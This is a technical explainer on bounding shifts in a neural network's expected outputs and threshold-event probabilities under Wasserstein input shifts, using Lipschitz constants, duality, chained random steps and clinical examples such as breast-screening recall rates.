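# Bounding how far a neural network's expected outputs and event probabilities can move under a Wasserstein input shift

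## Shifted inputs, transport distance and Lipschitz functions

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs people test a neural network on and the inputs it later receives in use. An average output or an alarm rate measured on one population of inputs gives, by itself, no information about another population. One way to bound how far the average output can move is to multiply the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the two populations are, by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Bounding the change in the probability of an event, such as the output crossing an alarm threshold, requires a further argument. The Wasserstein distance goes back to 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a pit of a different shape with the least effort, and computer scientists still call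 it the earth mover's distance.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google network silently alongside the human readers at two London breast screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The network turns four X-ray images into a cancer score and flags a woman for recall when the score passes a threshold, which the researchers had set on images from 2016. They had planned to keep its recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks, they found the network flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold, but the network still ranked cases as well as before, with a 0.98 chance on both the old and new images that a breast with cancer scored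 higher than one without. Equipment was probably part of the reason for the shift, since even within the earlier data the network recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

Moving a network to new data can spoil its ranking of patients as well as misplace its threshold. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, built on data from Boston, and applied it unchanged elsewhere. Its ranking score was 0.942 on the Boston data, 0.834 and 0.868 on two other databases, and 0.489 in Amsterdam, where random ranking would score about 0.5. That score depends on which patients died as well as on the network's outputs, so a bound on the outputs alone could have limited how far the predicted risks drifted,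 but could not have ruled out the fall to 0.489.

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 time-varying measurements across three intensive-care databases. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum alike. But with 216,536 patient stays in the data, even small differences can be statistically significant. The two American databases had the highest number of significant differences (29) but the lowest number of medium or large ones (seven). Bounding a network's behaviour requires measuring the size of the shift across all inputs jointly, in units that match the network's sensitivity.

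### Averages and events

P is the nominal distribution, under which the network was measured or modelled, and Q is the shifted distribution its inputs may come from instead. In the screening case, P describes the images from 2016 and Q those from 2023–24. We assume the network's output on an input x is a single number, f(x). The expected output, $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$, is the average of f(x) over inputs drawn from P. If P gives equal weight to three inputs with outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the expected output is 0.4.

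An event is a yes-or-no condition, for instance that the output reaches a threshold t. Its indicator is a function that equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. With t = 0.6, the indicator takes the values 0, 0 and 1 on the three inputs above, and its average, 1/3, is the probability of the event. So a recall rate is also an expectation, of an indicator rather than of f. For both expected outputs and event probabilities, the question is how far the average of a function can move when Q replaces P. Events are harder to handle because the indicator jumps from 0 to 1, while f itself may change gently.

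### Couplings and the cost of a shift

A distance between populations is built from a distance between single inputs, called the ground distance d(x, y). Between the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the Euclidean distance is 5, the sum of the coordinate changes is 7, and the largest coordinate change is 4. Any of these can serve as the ground distance. Rescaling the variables changes the ground distance and every quantity computed from it. For example, Pardo and colleagues' network reads blood pressure in a range from 10 to 150 and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in a range from 0.2 to 20. On the raw numbers, a one-unit change in either would count the same.

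A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two inputs, X and Y, in which X follows P and Y follows Q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares the two distributions to piles of sand and a coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, which specifies how much sand moves from each place in the first pile to each place in the second.

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 0.1 and half at 1.1. One coupling sends 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.1, so the average distance moved is 0.1. A crossed coupling sends 0 to 1.1 and 1 to 0.1, for an average of 1. The independent coupling splits the mass equally among the four possible moves, for an average of 0.55. The order-1 Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance over all couplings, which here is 0.1.

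For a general order p ≥ 1, the distance uses the p-th power mean of the moves:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[d(X,Y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The infimum is taken over all couplings of P and Q. Raising the lengths to a higher power gives long moves more weight. At order infinity, only the longest move counts. More precisely, each coupling has a smallest length that no positive share of the mass exceeds, and W∞ is the minimum of that length over all couplings.

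Two properties make these distances practical. First, as Panaretos and Zemel (2018) point out in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, any coupling gives an upper bound on the distance, so a valid bound doesn't require the optimal coupling. Second, the distance between two point masses is the ground distance between the points. Total variation, a common alternative, lacks the second property. It is the transport distance that results when the ground distance between any two distinct points is set to 1, so point masses at different points are at distance 1 however near or far apart the points are.

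### Two distances by hand

Suppose first that every input shifts by the same vector a, as when a recalibrated scanner adds the same small offset to every image. Coupling each x with x + a makes every move have length ‖a‖, so the distance is at most ‖a‖ for every order, including infinity. Under any coupling, the average of Y − X is a, the difference between the means of Q and P. The average length of the moves is at least the length of their average, so the distance is also at least ‖a‖ and must equal it. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022), a paper on strategic communication, gives this argument in a lemma, which states that the order-p distance is at least the distance between the means and that a translation attains this bound.

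Suppose a share η of the mass moves a distance R and the rest stays where it is. The average move is ηR, so W₁ is at most ηR. If all of the moved mass travels in the same direction, the means also differ by ηR, and W₁ equals ηR. Otherwise W₁ can be much smaller. For example, if half the mass moves from 0 to 1 and the other half moves from 1 to 0, the average move is 1, but the distribution is unchanged and W₁ is 0. A Wasserstein distance depends only on the starting and ending distributions, however the mass moved between them.

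### Which shifts a ball contains

The Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ρ around P is the set of all distributions Q with $W_p(P,Q)\le\rho$. The radius has the same units as the ground distance and must be estimated from data or set by judging how far the inputs can drift. If P is a point mass at 0 on the real line, the order-1 ball of radius 0.1 contains both the point mass at 0.1 and the distribution with 90% of its mass at 0 and 10% at 1.

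For a given radius, the ball is largest at order 1 and smallest at order infinity. To see why, fix a coupling and look at its moves. If half the mass stays put and half moves by 2, the average move is 1, the root-mean-square move is about 1.41 and the longest is 2. The power mean of a set of lengths never falls as the power rises, a consequence of Jensen's inequality. Because this holds for every coupling, it survives taking the cheapest coupling on each side, and Kuhn and colleagues obtain

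$$W_1(P,Q)\le W_p(P,Q)\le W_\infty(P,Q).$$

Any Q within ρ of P at order infinity is therefore within ρ at every lower order. The converse fails because an order-1 bound allows a small share of the mass to move very far. Suppose P is a point mass and Q moves a share η of it to a point at distance R. Only one coupling exists, so the distance between P and Q is exactly $\eta^{1/p}R$ at finite order p, and R at order infinity. With ρ = 0.005 and R = 0.5, η can be at most 1% at order 1, 0.01% at order 2, and zero at order infinity.

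The choice of order is therefore an assumption about which input shifts can occur. An order-infinity ball suits small disturbances that may affect every input, as in the usual picture of an adversarial attack, where someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. An order-1 ball also covers rare, large changes, such as one clinic in a hundred sending badly exposed images, provided that the share of inputs changed times the distance they move stays within the radius. Because the order-1 ball contains more distributions at the same radius, a bound over it can only be weaker or equal.

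### Lipschitz functions

The other number describes the network. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Lipschitz functions are named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician at Bonn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes a function's smallest Lipschitz constant L as the slope of the steepest line segment between any two points on its graph. For example, 3x − 1 has constant 3. The function x² has constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, but it has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line because it gets steeper without limit.

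The parts of ordinary networks are Lipschitz. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers by 0, has constant 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Proving a constant for a whole network from its parts is a separate problem. Any number above the network's smallest constant is also valid but gives a looser bound.

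A decision that jumps at a threshold is not Lipschitz. For example, the indicator of the event x ≥ 0.9 changes by 1 between the inputs 0.8999 and 0.9001, which are 0.0002 apart, giving a slope of 5,000. Halving the gap doubles the slope, so no finite L works. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier's predicted class also jumps at a decision boundary, and that the term "Lipschitz classifier" refers to the scores behind the decision.

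L and the Wasserstein distance both depend on the ground distance, and they must use the same one. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ and move the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so that the output rises by 2. In the Euclidean distance, the move has length √2 and f has Lipschitz constant √2. If the ground distance adds up the coordinate changes, the length is 2 and the constant is 1. If it takes the largest coordinate change, the length is 1 and the constant is 2. The product of length and constant is 2 in each case. But combining the length from the largest-change distance with the constant from the summed distance gives 1 × 1 = 1, half the actual change in the output. This mistake is easy to make when ρ comes from one piece of software and L from another.

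### The running example

A network small enough to check by hand will serve for the calculations that follow. It has one input and two ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, and the output equals x. Above 1, the second unit cancels further growth, so the output stays at 1. The steepest slope is 1, so L = 1.

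The nominal distribution P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. On that interval f(x) = x, so the expected output is 0.5. The event of interest is an output of at least t = 0.9, which happens exactly when x ≥ 0.9 and has probability 0.1 under P. The Wasserstein radius is ρ = 0.005, and the order is 1 unless stated otherwise.

A radius of 0.005 looks tiny next to an interval of length 1, but quite different shifts fit inside it. On the real line the cheapest coupling keeps the inputs in order, matching the lowest 1% of P with the lowest 1% of Q and so on upwards, and Panaretos and Zemel give the resulting formulas. They yield these distances for three shifts of P:

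| Shift | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input rises by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1% of the mass, taken evenly from the lower half of the interval, rises by 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0058 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% of the mass, taken evenly from the whole interval, rises by 5 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 5 |

In the middle row, W∞ is only 0.01 even though some inputs rise by 0.5. The distance is a minimum over couplings, and another coupling produces the same Q by moving many inputs up slightly, none by more than 0.01. In the last row, every coupling has to move some mass from below 1 to near 6. All three shifts lie on the edge of the order-1 ball, but a ball of the same radius at order 2 or infinity contains only the first.

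## The bound on expected outputs, for one network and for a chain

If f has Lipschitz constant L and the shifted distribution Q lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of P, the expected output can move by at most the product of the two numbers:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big|\le L\rho.$$

To prove this, take any coupling (X, Y) of P and Q. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big| &= \big|\mathbb{E}[f(Y)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big|\\
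&= \big|\mathbb{E}[f(Y)-f(X)]\big|\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(Y)-f(X)\big|\\
&\le L\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q under any coupling. The second follows from linearity, since the difference of two averages is the average of the differences even when X and Y depend on each other. The third takes absolute values, which keeps rises and falls in the output from cancelling. The fourth applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair separately.

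The left-hand side does not depend on the coupling, so the inequality still holds when we take the infimum over all couplings on the right. That infimum is W₁(P, Q), which is at most ρ. The argument does not require f to be a neural network, and *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) uses the same steps for computer programs that make random draws.

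The proof needs the averages to exist. The usual condition is a finite first moment, meaning that the average distance from some fixed input e to an input drawn from P is finite. Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions*, prove that this holds exactly when every Lipschitz function has a finite expectation. The condition is sufficient because |f(x)| ≤ |f(e)| + L d(x, e) for any function f with Lipschitz constant L. It is also necessary because the distance to e is itself a function with Lipschitz constant 1.

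The condition always holds when the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. It fails for a distribution that puts probability 1/2 on 2, 1/4 on 4, 1/8 on 8 and so on, because every term adds 1 to the mean. Checking the condition for P is enough because, by the triangle inequality, the average distance from e under Q is at most the average under P plus W₁(P, Q).

### The running example

For the two-unit network, L = 1 and ρ = 0.005. The mean output is 0.5 under P, so it stays between 0.495 and 0.505 for every Q in the ball.

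The mean output can reach both ends of the range. Half of the mass lies between 0 and 0.5, so raising each of those inputs by 0.01 gives an average move of 0.005 over the whole distribution. All the moved inputs stay on the sloping part of f, and the mean output rises to exactly 0.505. Lowering the upper half by 0.01 instead brings the mean output down to 0.495.

Other shifts of the same size don't reach the bound. Raising every input by 0.005 pushes the top 0.5% of them past 1, where the output stays at 1, so the mean reaches only 0.5049875. Raising 0.1% of the inputs by 5 also uses the full radius, but it adds only 0.0005 to the mean, a tenth of what the bound allows, because most of each increase is above 1.

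### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

With L = 1, the proof shows that no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have expectations under P and Q that differ by more than W₁(P, Q). Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that some of these functions come as close to that limit as one likes:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\varphi\ \text{with constant }1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]\Big),$$

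where the supremum is the least upper bound over all such functions φ. Multiplying φ by L gives a function with constant L and a difference L times as large. So for a given P and Q, L·W₁(P, Q) is the smallest number that bounds the change for every L-Lipschitz function at once. Someone who knows only the constant and the distance cannot improve on the product. A particular network may still move far less (a constant one does not move at all), and finding out how much less takes further information about that network.

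The theorem also gives a way to check a distance by hand. Suppose P has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, and Q has half at −2 and half at 2. Moving each half outwards by 1 gives a coupling with an average move of 1, so W₁ is at most 1. The function φ(x) = x has expectation 0 under both distributions, so it gives only the lower bound 0. But φ(x) = |x| also has Lipschitz constant 1, and its expectation is 1 under P and 2 under Q, so W₁ is at least 1 and therefore equals 1. Any function with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a lower bound, and when that bound matches the upper bound from a coupling, the function and the coupling are both optimal.

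The dual problem, which Kuhn and colleagues explain through prices, shows why such a function should always exist. Suppose a carrier offers to turn the pile P into the pile Q, buying sand at each place x for a price u(x) and selling it at each place y for a price v(y). The owner will accept only if v(y) − u(x) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y, since otherwise moving the sand without the carrier would be cheaper. The carrier's profit is E_Q[v] − E_P[u]. By the duality theorem for transport problems, the largest possible profit equals the smallest possible transport cost.

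What remains is to replace the two price functions by one, which Kuhn and colleagues do in their survey of distributionally robust optimization. Given the buying prices u, the highest selling price the owner will tolerate at y is

$$v(y)=\inf_x\big(u(x)+d(x,y)\big).$$

For each fixed x, the expression in brackets changes by at most the distance that y moves, and taking an infimum preserves this bound, so v has Lipschitz constant 1. With v fixed, the lowest buying price the owner will accept at x is the supremum of v(y) − d(x, y) over all y. Because v has Lipschitz constant 1, this difference is at most v(x), with equality at y = x. The lowest acceptable price is therefore v(x), and the profit becomes E_Q[v] − E_P[v], the expression in the theorem.

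Leonid Kantorovich published the transport problem, its dual and a test for optimal plans in a short note in 1942. Vershik, in *Kantorovich metric*, gives the test in its later form: a coupling is optimal exactly when some function with Lipschitz constant 1 changes by exactly the distance moved, for almost every move, as |x| does in the example above. The link to Lipschitz functions came later. Vershik (2007), in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, recalls hearing in the spring of 1957 from Kantorovich's pupil G. Sh. Rubinstein that he had finally understood how to turn the transport cost into a norm whose dual space consists of Lipschitz functions. Kantorovich and Rubinstein published the theory in 1958. The distance is now usually named after Leonid Wasserstein, one of several people who rediscovered it without knowing of this work.

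The original theorem covered compact spaces. Ok and Weaver note that later mathematicians extended it to every separable metric space, provided that P and Q have finite first moments. A space is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the points with rational coordinates do in ordinary n-dimensional space. Every input space that matters for neural networks is separable.

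### Other orders, vector outputs and losses

The bound carries over unchanged to Wasserstein balls of any order p ≥ 1, including infinity, because W₁(P, Q) ≤ W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ. A ball of higher order contains fewer distributions, but this can tighten the bound only when more is known about f than L. For example, shifting every input by the same vector a of Euclidean length ρ moves the distribution by a distance of ρ at every order, and it raises the mean of the linear function with slope L in the direction of a by exactly Lρ.

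Many networks output a vector, for instance one score per class. The Lipschitz condition then reads ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L d(x, y), and the same proof gives

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big\|\le L\rho,$$

since the length of an average vector is at most the average length. With L = 1 in the Euclidean norm and ρ = 0.005, the vector of mean scores moves by at most 0.005, and so does each mean score on its own. The gap between two classes' scores has constant √2·L, because the two scores can move in opposite directions, so the mean gap moves by at most about 0.0071.

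Switching norms on the output multiplies the bound by a factor that grows with the output's dimension. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about networks that control robots in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, where they bound the Euclidean length of the output change by m times the largest change in any of the m outputs. A factor of √m would be enough, since the squared length is a sum of m terms, each at most the square of the largest change.

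What people usually care about is a loss or reward computed from the output. If a function g has constant G, then g(f(x)) has constant GL, and its expectation moves by at most GLρ. Some common losses need care:

- The squared error has constant 2 in the network's output if outputs and labels both lie between 0 and 1. If outputs are unlimited, it has no constant at all.
- The log loss −log p has no constant as a function of the probability p, because it grows without limit near p = 0. If the network computes p from a score s by p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the same loss has constant 1 as a function of s.

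Prediction errors depend on the true label as well as the input, so bounding the expected error requires a bound on the shift in their joint distribution. For the absolute error |f(x) − y|, the distance between two labelled examples can be defined as the distance between their inputs plus the difference between their labels. The error then has Lipschitz constant L or 1, whichever is larger. The radius must cover changes in the labels as well as the inputs, because similar patients may die more often at another hospital.

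Kuhn and colleagues also apply the argument to the choice of a network. Suppose every candidate in a family has a loss with constant L. Each expected loss moves by at most Lρ, so the smallest expected loss in the family does too. A network that was the best of the family under P is within 2Lρ of the best under Q, because its own expected loss may rise by up to Lρ while the smallest falls by up to Lρ.

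### From the mean to the whole output distribution

Applying f to both members of a coupled pair gives a coupling of the outputs, f(X) and f(Y), in which no move is more than L times as long as the corresponding move between inputs. Writing f(P) for the distribution of the output when the input follows P, it follows that

$$W_p\big(f(P),f(Q)\big)\le L\,W_p(P,Q)$$

at every order. So the network maps the ball of radius ρ around P into the ball of radius Lρ around f(P). This contains much more information than the bound on the mean. When the output is a single number, W₁ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, a formula that Vershik gives for the line. In the running example, the probability that the output reaches t therefore changes by at most 0.005 on average over thresholds t from 0 to 1. At one chosen threshold it can change by more.

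The output ball of one network can serve as the input ball of the next stage. Suppose one network cleans up an image and another grades the result, with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂. If both constants use the same distance on cleaned images, the distribution of grades lies within L₂L₁ρ of its nominal distribution. If the grading network also reads the original image, its input is the pair (x, f₁(x)). The map from x to this pair has constant 1 + L₁ when the distance between pairs is the sum of the two component distances. The bound is then L₂(1 + L₁)ρ, where L₂ uses the same distance on pairs.

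### Random steps

Chains often contain steps that are random even when the input is fixed, such as sensor noise or a sampled action. Such a step assigns to each input x a distribution K(x) of results. It has constant L if nearby inputs give nearby distributions:

$$W_1\big(K(x),K(y)\big)\le L\,d(x,y)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A step that adds noise Z, independent of the input, has a constant of exactly 1. If the same draw of Z is added to two inputs x and y, the results x + Z and y + Z are as far apart as x and y were, so the constant is at most 1. It is also at least 1, because the means of the two output distributions still differ by y − x. The Wasserstein distance between those distributions therefore equals the distance between x and y, even if the noise blurs an image beyond recognition.

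Noise whose size depends on the input can increase a step's constant. Suppose the step returns x + s(x)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable and the scale s has constant 0.5. The average size of Z is about 0.80, so using the same Z for both inputs gives a constant of 1 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 1.4. If a step instead tosses a fair coin to choose between two networks with constants 1 and 3, using the same toss for both inputs gives the average constant, 2, rather than the larger one.

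Sampling from a list of actions fits the same definition. Many control networks compute m scores, convert them to probabilities with softmax, and draw an action. Wu and colleagues prove that if the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the total variation distance between the action distributions for two inputs is at most m²L/2 times the distance between the inputs. Total variation is a transport distance, so m²L/2 is a Lipschitz constant for the sampling step. Always picking the action with the highest score has no such constant, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can switch the action.

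The Lipschitz constants of random steps multiply, just as those of networks do. Barthe and colleagues prove this for discrete distributions, to avoid measure theory, by gluing couplings together. They start with a coupling of the first step's results and, for each pair it can produce, choose a good coupling of the next step's results from that pair. Drawing a pair from the first coupling, and then drawing from the coupling chosen for that pair, gives a coupling of the final results. Its average distance is at most L₂ times the average distance after the first step.

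### Errors that accumulate

In a long chain, each step may also bring in an error of its own. Suppose engineers predict a machine's behaviour with a simulator. From a state x, the simulator draws the next state from K(x), while the real machine follows a slightly different distribution K′(x), never more than ε away in W₁. Let eₜ be the distance between the simulated and the real distribution of states after t steps. By the triangle inequality, the next distance is at most the distance that K produces from the two current distributions, plus the distance between K and K′ started from the real one:

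$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon.$$

Only the simulator needs a proven constant. The real machine only has to stay within ε of it at each step, and it is enough if this holds on average over the states that the machine actually visits. Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying the inequality T times gives

$$e_T\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

An initial shift of size ρ adds L^T ρ. For ε = 0.01 and no initial shift, the bound takes these values:

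| Steps T | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 73 |

When L is below 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), here 0.1, however long the chain is. When L is above 1, the total grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the early errors contribute the most. With L = 1.2 and 20 steps, the error from the first step grows to 0.32, while the error from the last step is still 0.01. The total bound is then 1.87, which is uninformative if the states lie between 0 and 1, because two distributions on that interval are at most 1 apart.

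The formula is exact for some chains. If the simulator multiplies its state by 1.2 at every step and the real machine multiplies by 1.2 and adds 0.01, the two drift apart by 1.87 in 20 steps, which equals the bound. A better bound for a long chain therefore needs a smaller constant, perhaps one that holds only in the region where the machine operates, or a constant proved for several steps together. Multiplying the constants of two steps with constant 1.2 each gives 1.44, but the constant for both steps together may be smaller, because the second step may undo part of the first step's stretching.

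A controller that acts on its own observations, over and over, is a chain with feedback. Wu and colleagues bound the loss of reward when every observation is off by at most ε. They count the reward k steps ahead with weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Let R be the largest reward for one step. Let L_r be the constant of the reward, and L_P the constant of the machine's next-state distribution in total variation, both as functions of state and action together. For a controller that always picks the same action in the same state, with constant L, and for small enough ε, the total discounted reward falls by at most

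$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma R L_P}{1-\gamma}\Big)L\varepsilon.$$

The term with L_r covers the immediate effect of a wrong action, and the term with L_P covers its effect on every later state. If all four constants (L, L_r, L_P and R) are 1 and ε is 0.005, the possible drop is 0.5 out of a maximum total of 10 when γ = 0.9, and 50 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. Looking ten times as far ahead multiplies the bound by a hundred, because each wrong action has more time to do damage and there are more chances to take one.

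### Proving constants for whole programs

For a chain of a few networks, multiplying the Lipschitz constants by hand is easy. Real systems also contain loops, branches and random draws. Since the 2010s, programming-language researchers have built formal methods for deriving a program's constants from its code. They call a program's Lipschitz property its sensitivity, and they call a program that makes random draws a probabilistic program.

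Barthe and colleagues devised a logic whose statements compare two runs of a program. Each statement specifies a distance between the starting states, a distance between the final states, and a function z ↦ az + b. It holds if, whenever the starting distance is z, some coupling of the final states has an average distance of at most az + b. The multiplier a corresponds to L and the added term b to ε. Running a second piece of program, with numbers a′ and b′, after the first gives z ↦ a′az + a′b + b′. Repeating a piece with the function z ↦ Lz + ε for T rounds, from a starting distance of zero, gives the accumulation formula. The logic uses only functions of the form az + b because their average over many values of z depends only on the average of z, so bounds on averages can pass from one step to the next.

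Their main example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly picks a random training example and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on it. To bound how much the trained network depends on any one example, we can compare runs on two training sets of n examples that differ in a single one, with both runs picking the same position in the list at every step. With probability 1/n they pick the example that differs, and the distance between their parameters grows by at most some amount c. Otherwise they make the same kind of adjustment from slightly different parameters, which doesn't increase the distance if the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small. Each step therefore adds at most c/n on average, so after T steps the expected distance is at most Tc/n. With 50,000 examples, 100,000 steps and c = 0.001, that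 is 0.002. Multiplying by the loss function's constant bounds the change in expected loss on any example. Neural network losses are not convex, however, so the constant of a single step can exceed 1.

The researchers built the logic into EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for probabilistic programs, and used it to check their main examples. They also added path coupling, a shortcut Bubley and Dyer introduced in 1997. Suppose the distance between two states is the number of single changes needed to turn one into the other. If any two states at distance 1 have results within an average distance c of each other, then any two states at distance k have results within an average distance kc. For a program whose input is a list of symbols, it would be enough to examine pairs of lists that differ in one place.

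Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, make the proof more like a calculation. Their method starts with the distance on the final states and works backwards through the program. For an assignment such as x ← 2x, it replaces x with 2x in the formula for the distance. For a random draw, it replaces the formula with its smallest average over couplings, or with its average under any coupling the user picks, which may be larger but is easier to compute. When the method reaches the start of the program, it gives a formula in the starting states that bounds the distance between the results.

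One of their applications is TD(0), a learning algorithm that estimates how much future reward follows from each state of a system. Each round replaces an estimate V by (1 − α)V + α(r + γV′), where r is a sampled reward, V′ is the estimate for a sampled next state, α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. If two runs start from different estimates but share all their samples, the rewards cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, and each round multiplies the largest gap between the estimates by at most 1 − α(1 − γ). For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this is 0.99, so after 500 rounds less than 1% of the initial gap remains and the starting estimates have little effect.

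A chain of bounds can lose accuracy even when the bound at each step is as tight as possible, because exact distances do not compose. Aguirre and colleagues show this with a small example. A program has a switch and two coins, x and y. Its first command flips x if the switch is on and y if it is off, and its second command flips the other coin. The example compares a run with the switch on to a run with it off, and the distance between their results is 0 if both coins agree and 1 otherwise. At the end, each run has two independent fair coins, so the distributions of results are identical and their distance is 0. But before the second command, the "on" run has already flipped x and the "off" run has already flipped y. For the results to agree, each run's second flip must match the coin already flipped in the other run, and even the best coupling makes both match only half the time. Working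 step by step therefore gives a distance of 1/2.

Branches are harder to handle. If one run passes an if-test and the other fails it, the basic calculus returns an infinite bound, so a hard threshold in the middle of a chain can leave the whole chain without a finite bound. Aguirre and colleagues give extra rules for some programs whose runs take different branches, but not a complete method. Loops that stop at a random time are difficult for a similar reason, since one run may finish before the other. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs with Randomized Variable-Dependent Termination Time* (2019) handles them by adding a fixed amount to the distance for each further iteration the loop is expected to run. Aguirre and colleagues also prove their calculus's bounds correct only for discrete distributions.

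### Conditioning on data

The language that Aguirre and colleagues analyse has commands for assigning, sampling, branching and looping, but not for conditioning, which keeps only the runs that agree with some observation. Discarding runs removes probability mass, and two inputs may lose different amounts. Distributions of unequal mass have no coupling, so the distance between them is infinite under Aguirre and colleagues' definition. Rescaling each distribution to a total mass of 1 restores the couplings, but requires dividing by the probability of the observation, which may be small.

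For example, suppose a hospital runs a network only on the 1% of patients with a rare condition. Under P, all of these patients have a measurement of 0. Under Q, half of them have a measurement of 1, and all other patients are unchanged. This shift moves 0.5% of the probability mass by a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.005. If the network outputs the measurement, its mean over all patients rises by 0.005, as the bound allows, but its mean over patients with the condition rises from 0 to 0.5.

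A bound is still possible if the observation depends smoothly on the input. Let ℓ(x), between 0 and 1, be the probability of the observation given the input x, and let ℓ have constant K. Let f also take values between 0 and 1, with constant L. After conditioning, the mean output under P is

$$m_P=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[f\ell]}{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]},$$

and likewise m_Q under Q. Now consider the function h = (f − m_Q)ℓ. Its expectation is 0 under Q, by the definition of m_Q, and (m_P − m_Q)·E_P[ℓ] under P. Both factors of h are at most 1 in size, so h has constant L + K, and the ordinary bound applied to h gives

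$$|m_Q-m_P|\le\frac{(L+K)\,\rho}{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}.$$

With L = K = 1 and ρ = 0.005, the conditional mean can move by at most 0.02 when the observation has probability 1/2 under P. If the probability is 1/100, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the output. Each further observation usually makes the combined data less probable, which shrinks the denominator and increases the bound.

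## Where a certified Lipschitz constant comes from

Sampling a network's gradients cannot certify L, because it gives only a lower bound on the smallest Lipschitz constant, and the shift bound needs an upper bound. For a differentiable network with a single output, the smallest Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the greatest length the gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Even after measuring the gradient at a million inputs, the function may be steeper at an input that was not sampled. Finding the smallest constant exactly is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) note in *ECLipsE*, so nobody expects a method that is both fast and exact for every network.

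### Multiplying the layers

The simplest certificate multiplies the constants of the layers. Write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm of a weight matrix W, its largest singular value. If a network has K linear layers and its activation functions have constant 1, then its Euclidean constant satisfies

$$L\le\|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

Computing this bound requires one singular value per layer, which is feasible for networks of almost any size. Activations with smaller constants lower the product. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid has constant 1/4 and softmax 1/2, where some earlier papers had used 1. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound about a million times larger.

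In the running example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 1). Its weights are 1 and 1, so its norm is √2. The second layer has weights 1 and −1, so its norm is also √2. The product is 2, but the true constant is 1. The first layer moves both hidden values by the same amount, while the second layer responds only to their difference. Multiplying the norms assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive, but here the two directions are perpendicular. Such a mismatch can occur at every layer, so Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, expect the product to be very loose for deep networks.

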